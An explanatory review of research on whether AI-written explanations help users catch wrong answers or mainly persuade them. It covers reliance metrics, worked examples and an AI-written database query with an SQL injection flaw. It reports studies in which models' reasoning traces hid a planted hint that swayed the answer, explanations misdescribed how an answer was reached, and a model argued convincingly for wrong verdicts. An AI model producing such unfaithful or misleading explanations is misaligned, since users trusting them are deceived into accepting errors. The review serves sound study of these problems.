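# How AI explanations affect user reliance and error detection, including in security-sensitive code

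## What counts as an explanation, and how reliance on it is measured

AI systems that answer questions, recommend decisions or write software usually give reasons along with their output. Researchers study whether those reasons help people tell right output from wrong or just make people more likely to accept any output. For example, a programmer asks a coding assistant for a function that looks up a customer's orders in a database and lets the visitor choose which column to sort by. The assistant returns a working query with a note saying that the query is safe from tampering because user input is passed as parameters, kept separate from the command. The note is right about the customer's name but wrong about the sort column, which the code pastes directly into the command. A visitor who edits that field can add instructions to the query and may be able to read other customers' records.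 Programmers call this attack SQL injection.

### Reasons for an answer, and accounts of how a model reached it

The assistant's note argues that the query is safe but doesn't describe how the model came to write it that way. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as the supporting detail that comes with an answer and describes why the answer is correct, not necessarily why the model produced it. This definition covers any text or graphics that a system gives as reasons for its answer, whether or not the reasons are good. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, rarely give an answer without an explanation. Kim and colleagues think this is probably because developers tune the models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed replies.

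Earlier research on explainable AI usually defined an explanation more narrowly, as a display of what drove the model's output. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment of this kind by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. A simple classifier gave a verdict, and some participants saw the review with words highlighted or coloured as a heatmap. This kind of classifier adds up a weight for each word, so colours that follow the weights show part of the real calculation. One group saw a random heatmap, which carried no information about the classifier.

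A language model has no short list of weights to display, so its users mostly get explanations as text. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared the common forms on exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The solutions came from DeepSeek R1, a model that produces intermediate text before it answers. Some participants read that intermediate text, called the reasoning trace. Others read a summary of the trace, which is roughly what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users instead of the full text. Another group read a post-hoc explanation, which a model writes after the answer to justify it. The fourth kind was a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer.

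DeepSeek V3, which had no part in producing the answers, wrote the post-hoc explanations. Participants still rated these explanations the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, in 83 percent of responses, compared with 56.5 percent for the reasoning traces. Readers' sense that they understand how a model reached its answer is evidently poor evidence that they do.

### Faithfulness

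Researchers call an explanation faithful to the extent that it describes what actually produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example of an unfaithful explanation. It traced the computations inside a Claude model as the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is correct and anyone could use it to check the sum, but it isn't the one the model used.

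Reasoning traces, which models write before they answer, can also omit what influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one towards a wrong option, such as a line reporting that a Stanford professor favoured it. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. A language model acting as judge found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. A rougher keyword count found words that pointed to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the traces but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it found them in 93 percent of the traces and none of the final answers. Someone who reads only the final answer therefore learns much less about how the model reached it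 than someone who reads the trace.

The exact percentages are uncertain. A different automatic classifier put the overall rate at 82.6 percent on the same cases, and Young found 74.8 percent for DeepSeek R1, where an earlier study with less explicit hints had found 39 percent. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the measure itself, arguing that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint, and can name the hint in a last check even though the hint had no influence on the reasoning. Even if this is right, when a trace leaves out the hint, the user cannot learn from it that a planted remark changed the answer.

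Readers also misjudge how the model uses the text in a reasoning trace. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted sentences from traces one at a time and reran the model to see which later sentences changed. They then asked 80 university-educated readers to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal would alter a given later sentence. The readers were right 29 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. In one example, a math problem about a man's weekly sprints, removing a filler remark about breaking the problem down changed the later sentence, but removing the sentence that gave the distances did not.

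A faithful explanation of bad reasoning still ends in a bad answer, and an unfaithful explanation, like the one about carrying the 1, can contain a good argument. The programmer with the database query can tell that the note is false by reading the line that builds the sort clause, without knowing what went on inside the model. The explanation's verifiability depends on how much work it takes to find that line, compared with writing the query from scratch.

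### Overreliance, underreliance and recovery

Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Measuring both requires two rates. The correct-acceptance rate, H, is the share of right answers that users accept, and the wrong-acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that they accept. The rate of underreliance is then 1 − H, and the rate of error detection, meaning the rejection of wrong answers, is 1 − F. The letters come from signal detection theory, which models how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI output. In Berger and colleagues' version, accepting correct advice is a "hit" and accepting incorrect advice is a "false alarm".

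Users who detect an error may still fail to correct it. Error recovery means that the user rejects the wrong answer and also gives the right one. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. With code, a programmer may distrust the assistant's query but write another with the same vulnerability.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found little agreement on how to measure it. Thirteen reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. Nine used "relative self-reliance", which is the share of people who kept their own answer among those who were right before they saw wrong advice. This is close to error recovery but narrower, because it leaves out people who start out wrong and work out the right answer only after seeing wrong advice.

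Measures like this one require participants to answer alone before they see the AI's answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments worked that way at least in part. The argument for this procedure, which the review takes from Max Schemmer and colleagues, is that acceptance alone is ambiguous, because a person who accepts a right answer may have judged it well or may already have had the same answer in mind. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) object that people may stick to their first guess, and that outside the laboratory they often make no independent decision before the AI's recommendation arrives. The second objection applies to programmers, who usually haven't written a query themselves before asking an AI for one.

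The choice affects the numbers substantially. Berger and colleagues examined cases where the AI contradicted a person's first judgment, using ten datasets from medicine, misinformation detection and other fields. People switched to the AI's answer in 34 percent of the cases where it was right (H) and kept their own correct answer in 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong, so F was 20 percent. The low H makes people seem reluctant to follow the AI. Over all cases, both rates would be higher, because people seldom drop an answer that matches the AI's. H values from the two kinds of experiment are therefore not directly comparable.

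### A worked example

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, and 80 of them are right. A user who sees only the answers accepts 60 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. When the answers come with explanations, the same user accepts 72 of the right ones and 17 of the wrong ones. A decision is correct if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
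|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 12 | 17 |
| H | 75% | 90% |
| F | 60% | 85% |
| H − F | 15 points | 5 points |
| d-prime | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 68 | 75 |

Judged by correct decisions, the explanations helped: 75 is more than 68. But the user now misses 17 errors instead of 12, and the gap between H and F has shrunk from 15 points to 5. That gap measures discrimination, how well the user separates right answers from wrong ones. It is zero for someone who accepts at random, at whatever rate, and 100 points for someone who never errs. ("False trust" in the sense of Palod and colleagues, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, goes from 17 to 19 percent.)

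Accuracy can rise while discrimination falls because most of the AI's answers are right to begin with. Schoeffer and colleagues work this out for a user who cannot tell right from wrong at all. If the AI is right in a share p of cases and such a user accepts a share A of its answers, the expected share of correct decisions is

A·p + (1 − A)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·A

If the AI is right more than half the time, 2p − 1 is positive, so accuracy rises steadily with A. People can therefore raise accuracy just by accepting more of the AI's answers, without judging which ones are right.

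In the example, p is 0.8. The user accepts 72 of 100 answers without explanations and 89 with them. Random acceptance at those rates would give 63.2 and 73.4 correct decisions, so the user's scores of 68 and 75 are higher by 4.8 and 1.6. In general, this surplus is 2p(1 − p) times H − F, so it shrinks in proportion to discrimination. The seven-point improvement combines a gain of 10.2 from greater willingness to accept with a loss of 3.2 from poorer judgment. A user who accepted every answer without checking would score 80, higher than either result. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a similar but more formal approach to separate the probability that a person follows the AI from the person's difficulty in telling the cases apart.

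Accuracy still matters. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the user in the example is better off with the explanations. But if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as it may with a vulnerability in a database query, five extra missed errors can outweigh twelve extra right answers. The accuracy figure doesn't show which case applies, because it combines both kinds of mistake. Sixteen of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported accuracy.

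### What d-prime adds

The other common measure of discrimination, d-prime, rests on a picture of how people decide. Every answer leaves the user with some impression of how right it looks. Right answers look better on average, but the impressions scatter, in a bell curve for the right answers and another for the wrong ones, and the two curves overlap. The user draws a line somewhere and accepts whatever lies above it. In the standard account, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out for a different purpose, d-prime is the distance between the two curves in units of their spread:

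d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations above or below the middle. A rate of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 16 percent becomes about −1. In the example, z(0.75) − z(0.60) is 0.67 − 0.25, or 0.42. With explanations, z(0.90) − z(0.85) is 1.28 − 1.04, or roughly 0.25.

The criterion c measures the position of the line and equals minus half the sum of z(H) and z(F). A negative c means the user leans towards accepting answers. In the example, c moves from −0.46 to −1.16. The accuracy figure had combined two changes that can now be seen separately. The user has become much more willing to accept answers and somewhat worse at telling which ones should be accepted.

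H − F and d-prime usually move together, but they can disagree near the ends of the scale. A user with an H of 99 percent and an F of 95 percent has a gap of only 4 points, yet a d-prime of 0.68, higher than either value in the table. Whether that user discriminates better depends on whether impressions follow bell curves of equal width, which is hard to establish from a handful of answers per person. Studies need to report both H and F, whichever summary they use.

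Small samples cause a more practical problem, because z is infinite when F is 100 percent. Palod and colleagues gave each participant four right and four wrong answers, so anyone who accepted all four wrong ones would have an F of 100 percent. The usual correction, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes it, adds one half to the count and one to the total, which turns four out of four into 4.5 out of 5, or 90 percent. That paper reverses the labels above, counting a caught error as a hit and a needless change to a true statement as a false alarm, but d-prime is the same either way.

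### Why trust ratings will not do

Many experiments also ask people how much they trust the system. Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude toward a system as a whole that develops over time, from reliance, which is what a person does with a particular recommendation. People follow advice they distrust when they are short of time, and override a system they trust when they feel sure of themselves.

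The larger problem is that a trust rating gives one number for the whole system, which can't show whether people accepted the AI's output in the right cases. In the worked example, the rating might well rise along with the 17 extra acceptances, and a designer who saw only the rating would conclude that the explanations had worked. Raees and Papangelis criticize simple agreement with the AI, which was recorded in eight of their 22 experiments, for much the same reason, because it measures how often people agree without considering whether they should have.

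### The same measures applied to code

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit, such as the unprotected sort column. Ordinary use seldom reveals one. The query in the opening case returns the right orders in the right sequence to every honest visitor. Programmers look for vulnerabilities partly with static analysis tools, which search code for likely flaws without running it. Such a tool might flag the line where the sort column enters the command, but it may also flag harmless lines. Programmers also rely on code review, in which a second programmer reads a change before it joins the main codebase. The change often arrives as a pull request, a proposed edit with a description, which the reviewer accepts or rejects.

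An AI system can give reasons at any of these points, either to support an assurance that the code is safe or a warning that it is flawed. Accepting a wrong assurance lets a vulnerability through, so for assurances, missed vulnerabilities depend on F. Accepting a wrong warning only wastes time repairing sound code, but rejecting a correct one leaves a vulnerability in place, so for warnings, missed vulnerabilities depend on H.

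Because vulnerabilities are rare, overall accuracy is even less informative for security than in the worked example. If one pull request in a hundred contains a vulnerability and the AI declares them all safe, a reviewer who approves every one is right 99 times out of 100 and has an F of 100 percent.

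## The view that explanations help people catch errors

Much of the early interest in explainable AI came from the hope that users would catch a system's mistakes if they could see its reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. The software lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can then use their own knowledge of flu to accept or reject the prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, make the same case for requirements such as safety and fairness, which designers can rarely measure completely. They argue that if a system explains its reasoning, people can at least check whether the reasoning is sound.

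Applied to a single answer, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A wrong answer usually needs a wrong step or a false fact to support it.
2. The explanation displays that step or fact.
3. The user can recognise it as wrong.
4. Users therefore reject more wrong answers when they see explanations.

If right answers come with sound support, H need not drop when F does, so users would get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The database query from the opening example fits this pattern, because the note's false claim about parameters leads the programmer to the line that disproves it. Without the note, the programmer might never have thought to check how the input gets into the query.

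People who hold this view also value explanations for other reasons. An applicant who is refused a loan needs to know the grounds in order to contest the decision, and Doshi-Velez and Kim cite European Union rules that were to give people a right to such an explanation. A lender may be unable to define discrimination precisely enough to program a system to avoid it, but may recognise it in a stated reason. Scientists hope to learn from explanations. These reasons would apply even if explanations never helped anyone reject a wrong answer, though the first two require faithful explanations. An applicant given a respectable reason instead of the real one will dispute the wrong thing. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanations from systems whose errors do little harm, or from those that long use has shown to be reliable, such as systems that sort mail by postal code.

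### Flaws that the explanation leaves out

Elementary logic supports the first premise. An argument with true statements and valid steps has a true conclusion, so a complete argument for a wrong answer must contain a false statement or an invalid step. But explanations are seldom complete arguments. Suppose the coding assistant had written only that the query passes the customer's name as a parameter, and that parameters protect against SQL injection. Both statements are true, but the query is still vulnerable because its safety also depends on the sort column, which the assistant did not mention. A reader who concludes from this explanation that the query is safe is adding the false assumption that no other input reaches the command.

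Language models readily write explanations of this kind. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) examined how models respond when a user asks them to explain an incorrect answer. The models frequently reframed the question or selected details that favoured the answer, and they can do both without stating anything false. The study's human raters agreed poorly with one another, so their ratings are weak evidence of how convincing the explanations were.

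Models also leave things out of their explanations when they haven't been asked to defend a wrong answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected step-by-step explanations from six models that work with both images and text, and used one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to classify the flaws. Missing steps were the most common flaw, ahead of contradictions and invented details.

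The second premise is better supported when the explanation describes how the model actually works. Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME, a tool that removes parts of an input, records how a classifier's output changes, and fits a short list of weighted features that approximates the classifier near that input. They tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on test data. The list showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group, which was an accident of that collection. Anyone who read the list would have good reason to distrust the classifier, even on messages it sorted correctly.

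This may be the best case for explanations as a way to expose errors, but it depends on the explanation faithfully reflecting how the model reached its answer. A language model that had to justify the same label in prose might well write about theology and never mention the header words. Reasoning traces can also leave out what influenced the answer, as Young's tests with planted hints showed. The argument therefore works for prose explanations only if the flaw appears in the stated reasons.

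### Whether readers notice the flaw

Park and colleagues also tested whether people notice flaws in a model's explanations. Each of 800 participants saw one picture and a short moral scenario, along with a model's verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable and a step-by-step explanation. The researchers had planted a flaw in most of the explanations, and they asked each participant whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

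| Explanation | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Given the false alarms in the first row, these rates correspond to a d-prime of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for missing steps. People can evidently recognise a flaw they can point to, but they do much worse with missing steps, the flaw that models produce most often.

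Participants who reported a planted flaw also agreed less with the verdict. Their agreement averaged 3.30 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.08 among those who missed the flaw and 4.21 for explanations without one. The direction of cause is uncertain, since people who disliked the verdict may have looked harder for flaws. Park and colleagues planted the flaws regardless of whether the verdict was correct, so the experiment measures how well people spot bad reasoning. A user who rejected every verdict supported by bad reasoning would reject some correct ones.

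In mathematics, errors in reasoning are more closely linked to wrong answers. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 university students worked solutions to school problems and asked them to find the wrong step. Students who read plain text identified the exact step 66.1 percent of the time, compared with 85.2 percent for students who used an interactive diagram linking each quantity to the ones it came from. The solutions had four to seven steps, so random guessing would succeed at most a quarter of the time.

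Those rates are high, but the conditions were favourable. The students could have solved the problems themselves, and nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90 percent on the simpler question of whether each was correct, more than the best group's 85.6 percent. The paper also reports the same test statistic for three different measures, which casts doubt on whether the differences are significant.

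In subjects other than mathematics, readers often need background knowledge to spot a false statement. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, argue for wrong verdicts on news headlines. One explanation defended a false headline about a Planned Parenthood event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a bus tour with a different name. Even if the tour was real, the headline wouldn't follow. Participants believed false headlines less when the explanation had a logical gap like this than when it didn't (p = 0.02), so they seem to have noticed some of these gaps.

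Readers get no such clue when an explanation is logically coherent but contains a false claim. The researchers checked the explanations themselves but appear to have missed one such error. Their table of examples lists the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true, with an "honest" explanation about matte black paint. Flight recorders are orange, as the explanation they labelled deceptive correctly states.

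### Whether users reject more wrong answers

Experiments that ask people to hunt for errors don't establish how people respond to explanations when they just want an answer. For explanations to help people catch errors, they must help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones, a property that *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) calls "error verifiability". Several experiments have tested this directly, and most of the results are unfavourable.

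In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from a model that was right 75 percent of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. The share of wrong advice that people overrode went from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, a change well within chance variation. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points, and all the gain came from cases where the AI was right. The task may help explain why the gain was limited to those cases. A price judgment weighs mileage, age, equipment and condition against each other, so an explanation can describe each of them accurately and still support the wrong verdict.

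Explanations had a worse result in medical diagnosis, which also involves weighing evidence. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The students had the kind of training that the doctor in the flu example relies on.

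Results in fact-checking are mixed. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), 80 online workers checked claims faster with a model's explanations than with a search engine and about as accurately overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations built around extracts from the evidence did not increase overreliance compared with no explanation.

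### Logic questions, where explanations helped

The result that best supports the view that explanations help people catch errors comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten four-option logic questions each from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 answered six of the ten correctly. The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of four groups. One group saw only the AI's answers, one also saw explanations by ChatGPT-5, one also saw explanations by a human expert, and one also saw a probability for each option.

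| What participants saw | Agreement with right answers (H) | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and model-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Model-written explanations did best on every measure, and only the people who saw them were more accurate than the AI by itself, at 60 percent. They beat the answer-alone group by 24 points, 16 from making better use of the AI's right answers and 8 from correcting more of its errors. The view predicts this improvement in error correction, which most other experiments have failed to find. Participants with explanations still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

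The gain in recovery is uncertain. Each group made 80 decisions on wrong AI answers, so the recovery rates of 47.5 and 27.5 percent represent 38 and 22 recoveries. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic, H(3) = 22.30, and the same effect size for both recovery and accuracy. Two different sets of numbers are very unlikely to give identical results, so one of them is probably a copying error. They report follow-up comparisons between groups only for accuracy, where model-written explanations have a clear advantage. For the difference in recovery, a rough calculation that treats the 80 decisions as independent gives p of about 0.01, but each person made four of those decisions, so the real uncertainty could be larger. The participants were students, and the researchers did no power analysis to estimate how many people the study needed.

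Participants also may not have recovered by spotting flaws. The prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options, and the researchers showed the text unedited, so participants saw a comment on the right option even when the AI had chosen another. They could have found the right answer by comparing the comments, without noticing any mistake in the case for the AI's choice. The recovery rate of 47.5 percent is consistent with this. People who rejected every wrong answer and then guessed among the other three options would recover only a third of the time, so many participants must have had some idea which option was correct. A person can also reject the AI's answer and then choose another wrong one, so the figures only put an upper limit on F, which is 52.5 percent with model-written explanations and 72.5 percent with the answer alone.

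The comparison with expert explanations is weaker than it looks, because researchers wrote all the "expert" explanations for wrong options. The explanations came from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), an earlier experiment in which explanations increased reliance even when the AI was wrong. Those for right options were based on a commercial preparation guide. The guide had none for wrong options, so the researchers in that experiment wrote their own to match its tone.

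### Visual puzzles, where they did not

Cohen and colleagues ran two further studies with RAVEN matrices, puzzles in which the solver works out the pattern in a grid of figures and picks the missing panel from eight options. In the first, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from DCNet, a neural network built for such puzzles.

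| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy and left confidence roughly unchanged. The explanation then raised confidence (p = .010) without improving accuracy, and its effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong AI answers. These results combine text and heatmap explanations. Participants had also committed to an answer twice before seeing an explanation, which left explanations less room to help.

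The second puzzle study avoided that problem by giving separate groups of 20 people different kinds of support from the start. The AI was again right on six puzzles in ten. People without AI support solved 24.6 percent of the puzzles, while the four groups with support solved between 53.5 and 60.5 percent and did not differ significantly from one another. Participants who read Claude's explanations agreed with 84.2 percent of its right answers and recovered from 16.2 percent of its errors, compared with 75.8 percent and 37.5 percent for those who saw DCNet's probabilities.

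The gap in recovery, 13 errors against 30 out of 80, is large and counts against the view that explanations help people catch errors. But a test across the four groups with AI support gave p = .055, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance. The two groups also saw errors by different models, on puzzles the researchers selected separately for each condition, so Claude's wrong answers may have been more tempting than DCNet's.

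### From a paradox to a difference between tasks

An earlier version of the paper, titled "The Persuasion Paradox", mainly concluded that explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without improving their decisions, and sometimes make those decisions worse. It already contained the LSAT result but treated it as only a partial exception because participants still missed many errors. The latest version, from November 2026, no longer describes a paradox. Cohen and colleagues now conclude that no form of support works best everywhere and that designers should match the support to the task. They also state plainly that the differences in recovery on the puzzles were not significant.

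The earlier version also presented a rule as the most accurate approach to the puzzles, but the latest version treats that rule only as a benchmark. The rule accepts the AI's answer when the AI's top probability is well ahead of its second, and otherwise keeps the person's own answer. The researchers calculated its score of 69.5 percent from the answers of the group that saw probabilities.

The new conclusion fits the data better, since a 24-point gain in accuracy is hard to reconcile with a general claim that explanations fail to improve decisions. It is still unclear why the tasks differ. The earlier version suggested that readers can check a verbal argument as written, but have to translate a text about a visual puzzle back into shapes. If so, the third premise would be true for logic questions and mostly false for the puzzles. None of the three studies isolates this cause, because the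 logic questions also came with a newer model, fewer options and comments on every option.

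## The view that explanations mainly persuade

Many researchers draw a bleaker lesson from experiments like these. They think explanations mainly make people more willing to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. They regard the puzzles on which explanations raised only confidence as typical, and the LSAT questions as the exception.

On this view, people rarely have time to check every statement they read, so they judge a text partly by features they can assess quickly, such as fluency, detail and an assured tone. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo call such features peripheral cues, meaning that they can change a reader's mind without the reader weighing the argument. Relying on these cues works fairly well with human authors, because someone who doesn't understand a subject usually struggles to write an orderly and detailed paragraph about it. But a language model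 can write such a paragraph for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

People also tend to stop asking "why?" once they have a satisfying explanation. Kim and colleagues cite research in which children were less likely to repeat a question when the first answer satisfied them. In the database example, the programmer who reads that user input is passed as parameters has a reason to think the query is safe, and may never look at the sort clause. But people do not always want explanations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which people acting as loan officers avoided explanations that might have shown their profitable decisions to be unfair.

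The shortcut and the early stop affect reliance differently. If fluent text just makes every answer look somewhat better, both bell curves of impressions in the signal detection picture move up by the same amount while the user's line stays put. The user in the worked example accepted 75 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones. If explanations raise every impression by half a standard deviation, H becomes 88 percent and F becomes 77 percent, while d-prime stays at 0.42. This user is no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones but misses more errors. If the explanation also replaces a check the user would otherwise have made, d-prime falls too.

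Much of the support for this view came from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021), the experiment behind Cohen and colleagues' expert explanations. According to *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), explanations in that experiment made people rely more on wrong answers without improving the joint performance of person and AI. A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues showed that explanations built from rules or lists of influential features often do not improve on what people achieve with the AI's prediction alone, according to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). Most readers find such lists hard to understand, so it was possible that explanations in plain prose would do better.

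### Trivia questions with and without reasons

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 attempts, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those, with an average confidence of 6.15 on a seven-point scale. One participant described explanations as "very important for having reliability on the answer". In a second round, participants tried follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases.

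The main experiment had 308 participants, and the researchers registered its design and analysis in advance. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses beforehand, varying whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once (a 2 × 2 × 2 design), on randomly assigned questions. Theta was therefore right half the time, but participants didn't know this and received no feedback. The researchers asked them not to search the web.

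Kim and colleagues wanted hard questions, so they wrote 32 from two National Geographic children's books of odd facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. One asked whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water (the lungs do). For the explanations, the researchers told ChatGPT which answer to defend, right or wrong, and lightly edited the result.

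| Theta's response | Agreement with right answers (H) | Agreement with wrong answers (F) | Wanted to ask a follow-up, right answers | Wanted to ask a follow-up, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% | 25.6% |

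Without sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points (p = .002) and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. The second increase could be due to chance in a sample of this size. But averaged over responses with and without sources, agreement with wrong answers rose from 73.2 to 79.9 percent with explanations, and a rough test that treats all the decisions as independent gives p < .01. Explanations very probably increased overreliance in this study, although they increased agreement with right answers by at least as much.

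The participants' ratings fit the proposed mechanism well. Kim and colleagues asked them to rate how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. When responses had explanations but no sources, participants on average rated wrong answers about as well justified as right ones (5.51 and 5.52). Their confidence in their own final answers also rose with explanations, from 4.55 to 5.26 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong.

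It is less clear that explanations made people stop looking further. With explanations, the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a right answer fell from 71.4 to 28.2 percent. This may reflect less curiosity, or it may be because the obvious question after a bare answer is "why?", which an explanation already answers. Participants also knew they would get no reply to their questions.

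The response times are more suggestive. Theta's explanation of its right answer to a question about Brazil's population adds about 80 words to the bare answer, which take about 20 seconds to read. Yet participants who got explanations without sources spent on average only 2 seconds longer on right answers and 10 seconds longer on wrong ones. These averages are noisy, but they suggest that people either skimmed the text or spent less time thinking for themselves. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) also found that many participants spent little time on the explanation.

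The choice of questions affects how far the result extends. Kim and colleagues selected questions on which the wrong answer sounds more likely, so participants who saw only Theta's answers agreed with more of the wrong ones than the right ones. Participants also had little knowledge to check the explanations against, whereas the doctor in the flu example would be much better able to notice a bad reason. The researchers also gave right and wrong answers explanations of the same form and similar length, which removed any clues that might appear in a model's writing when the model makes a mistake unprompted.

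### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources had a different effect from explanations. When Theta gave no explanation, links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 73.4 percent and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2 to 68.2 percent. The links came from Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, and led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which AI search engines frequently gave inaccurate sources, so users can't always count on links of this quality.

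Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who didn't and 19.5 percent when there were no links. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may arise because more careful or doubtful readers were more likely to do so. Even after opening a source, people agreed with Theta's wrong answer in nearly two-thirds of cases.

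Sources also persuade somewhat even when people don't read them. Adding links to a bare wrong answer raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43, although people opened a link in only 28 percent of those cases. Several participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and one called their absence a red flag.

Explanations seem to undo much of the benefit of sources. When Theta was wrong and gave links, adding an explanation raised agreement from 68.2 to 76.9 percent. If explanations discourage checking, people who see one should open fewer links. They opened links slightly less often, by 3 points when the answer was right, but the difference was not significant (p = .086).

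Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent of the time when it was consistent (p = .002). Some readers therefore used the explanation to catch the error, consistent with the error-catching view. But people agreed with 73.2 percent of wrong answers that had no explanation, so a contradiction only reduced agreement to roughly the level seen without an explanation.

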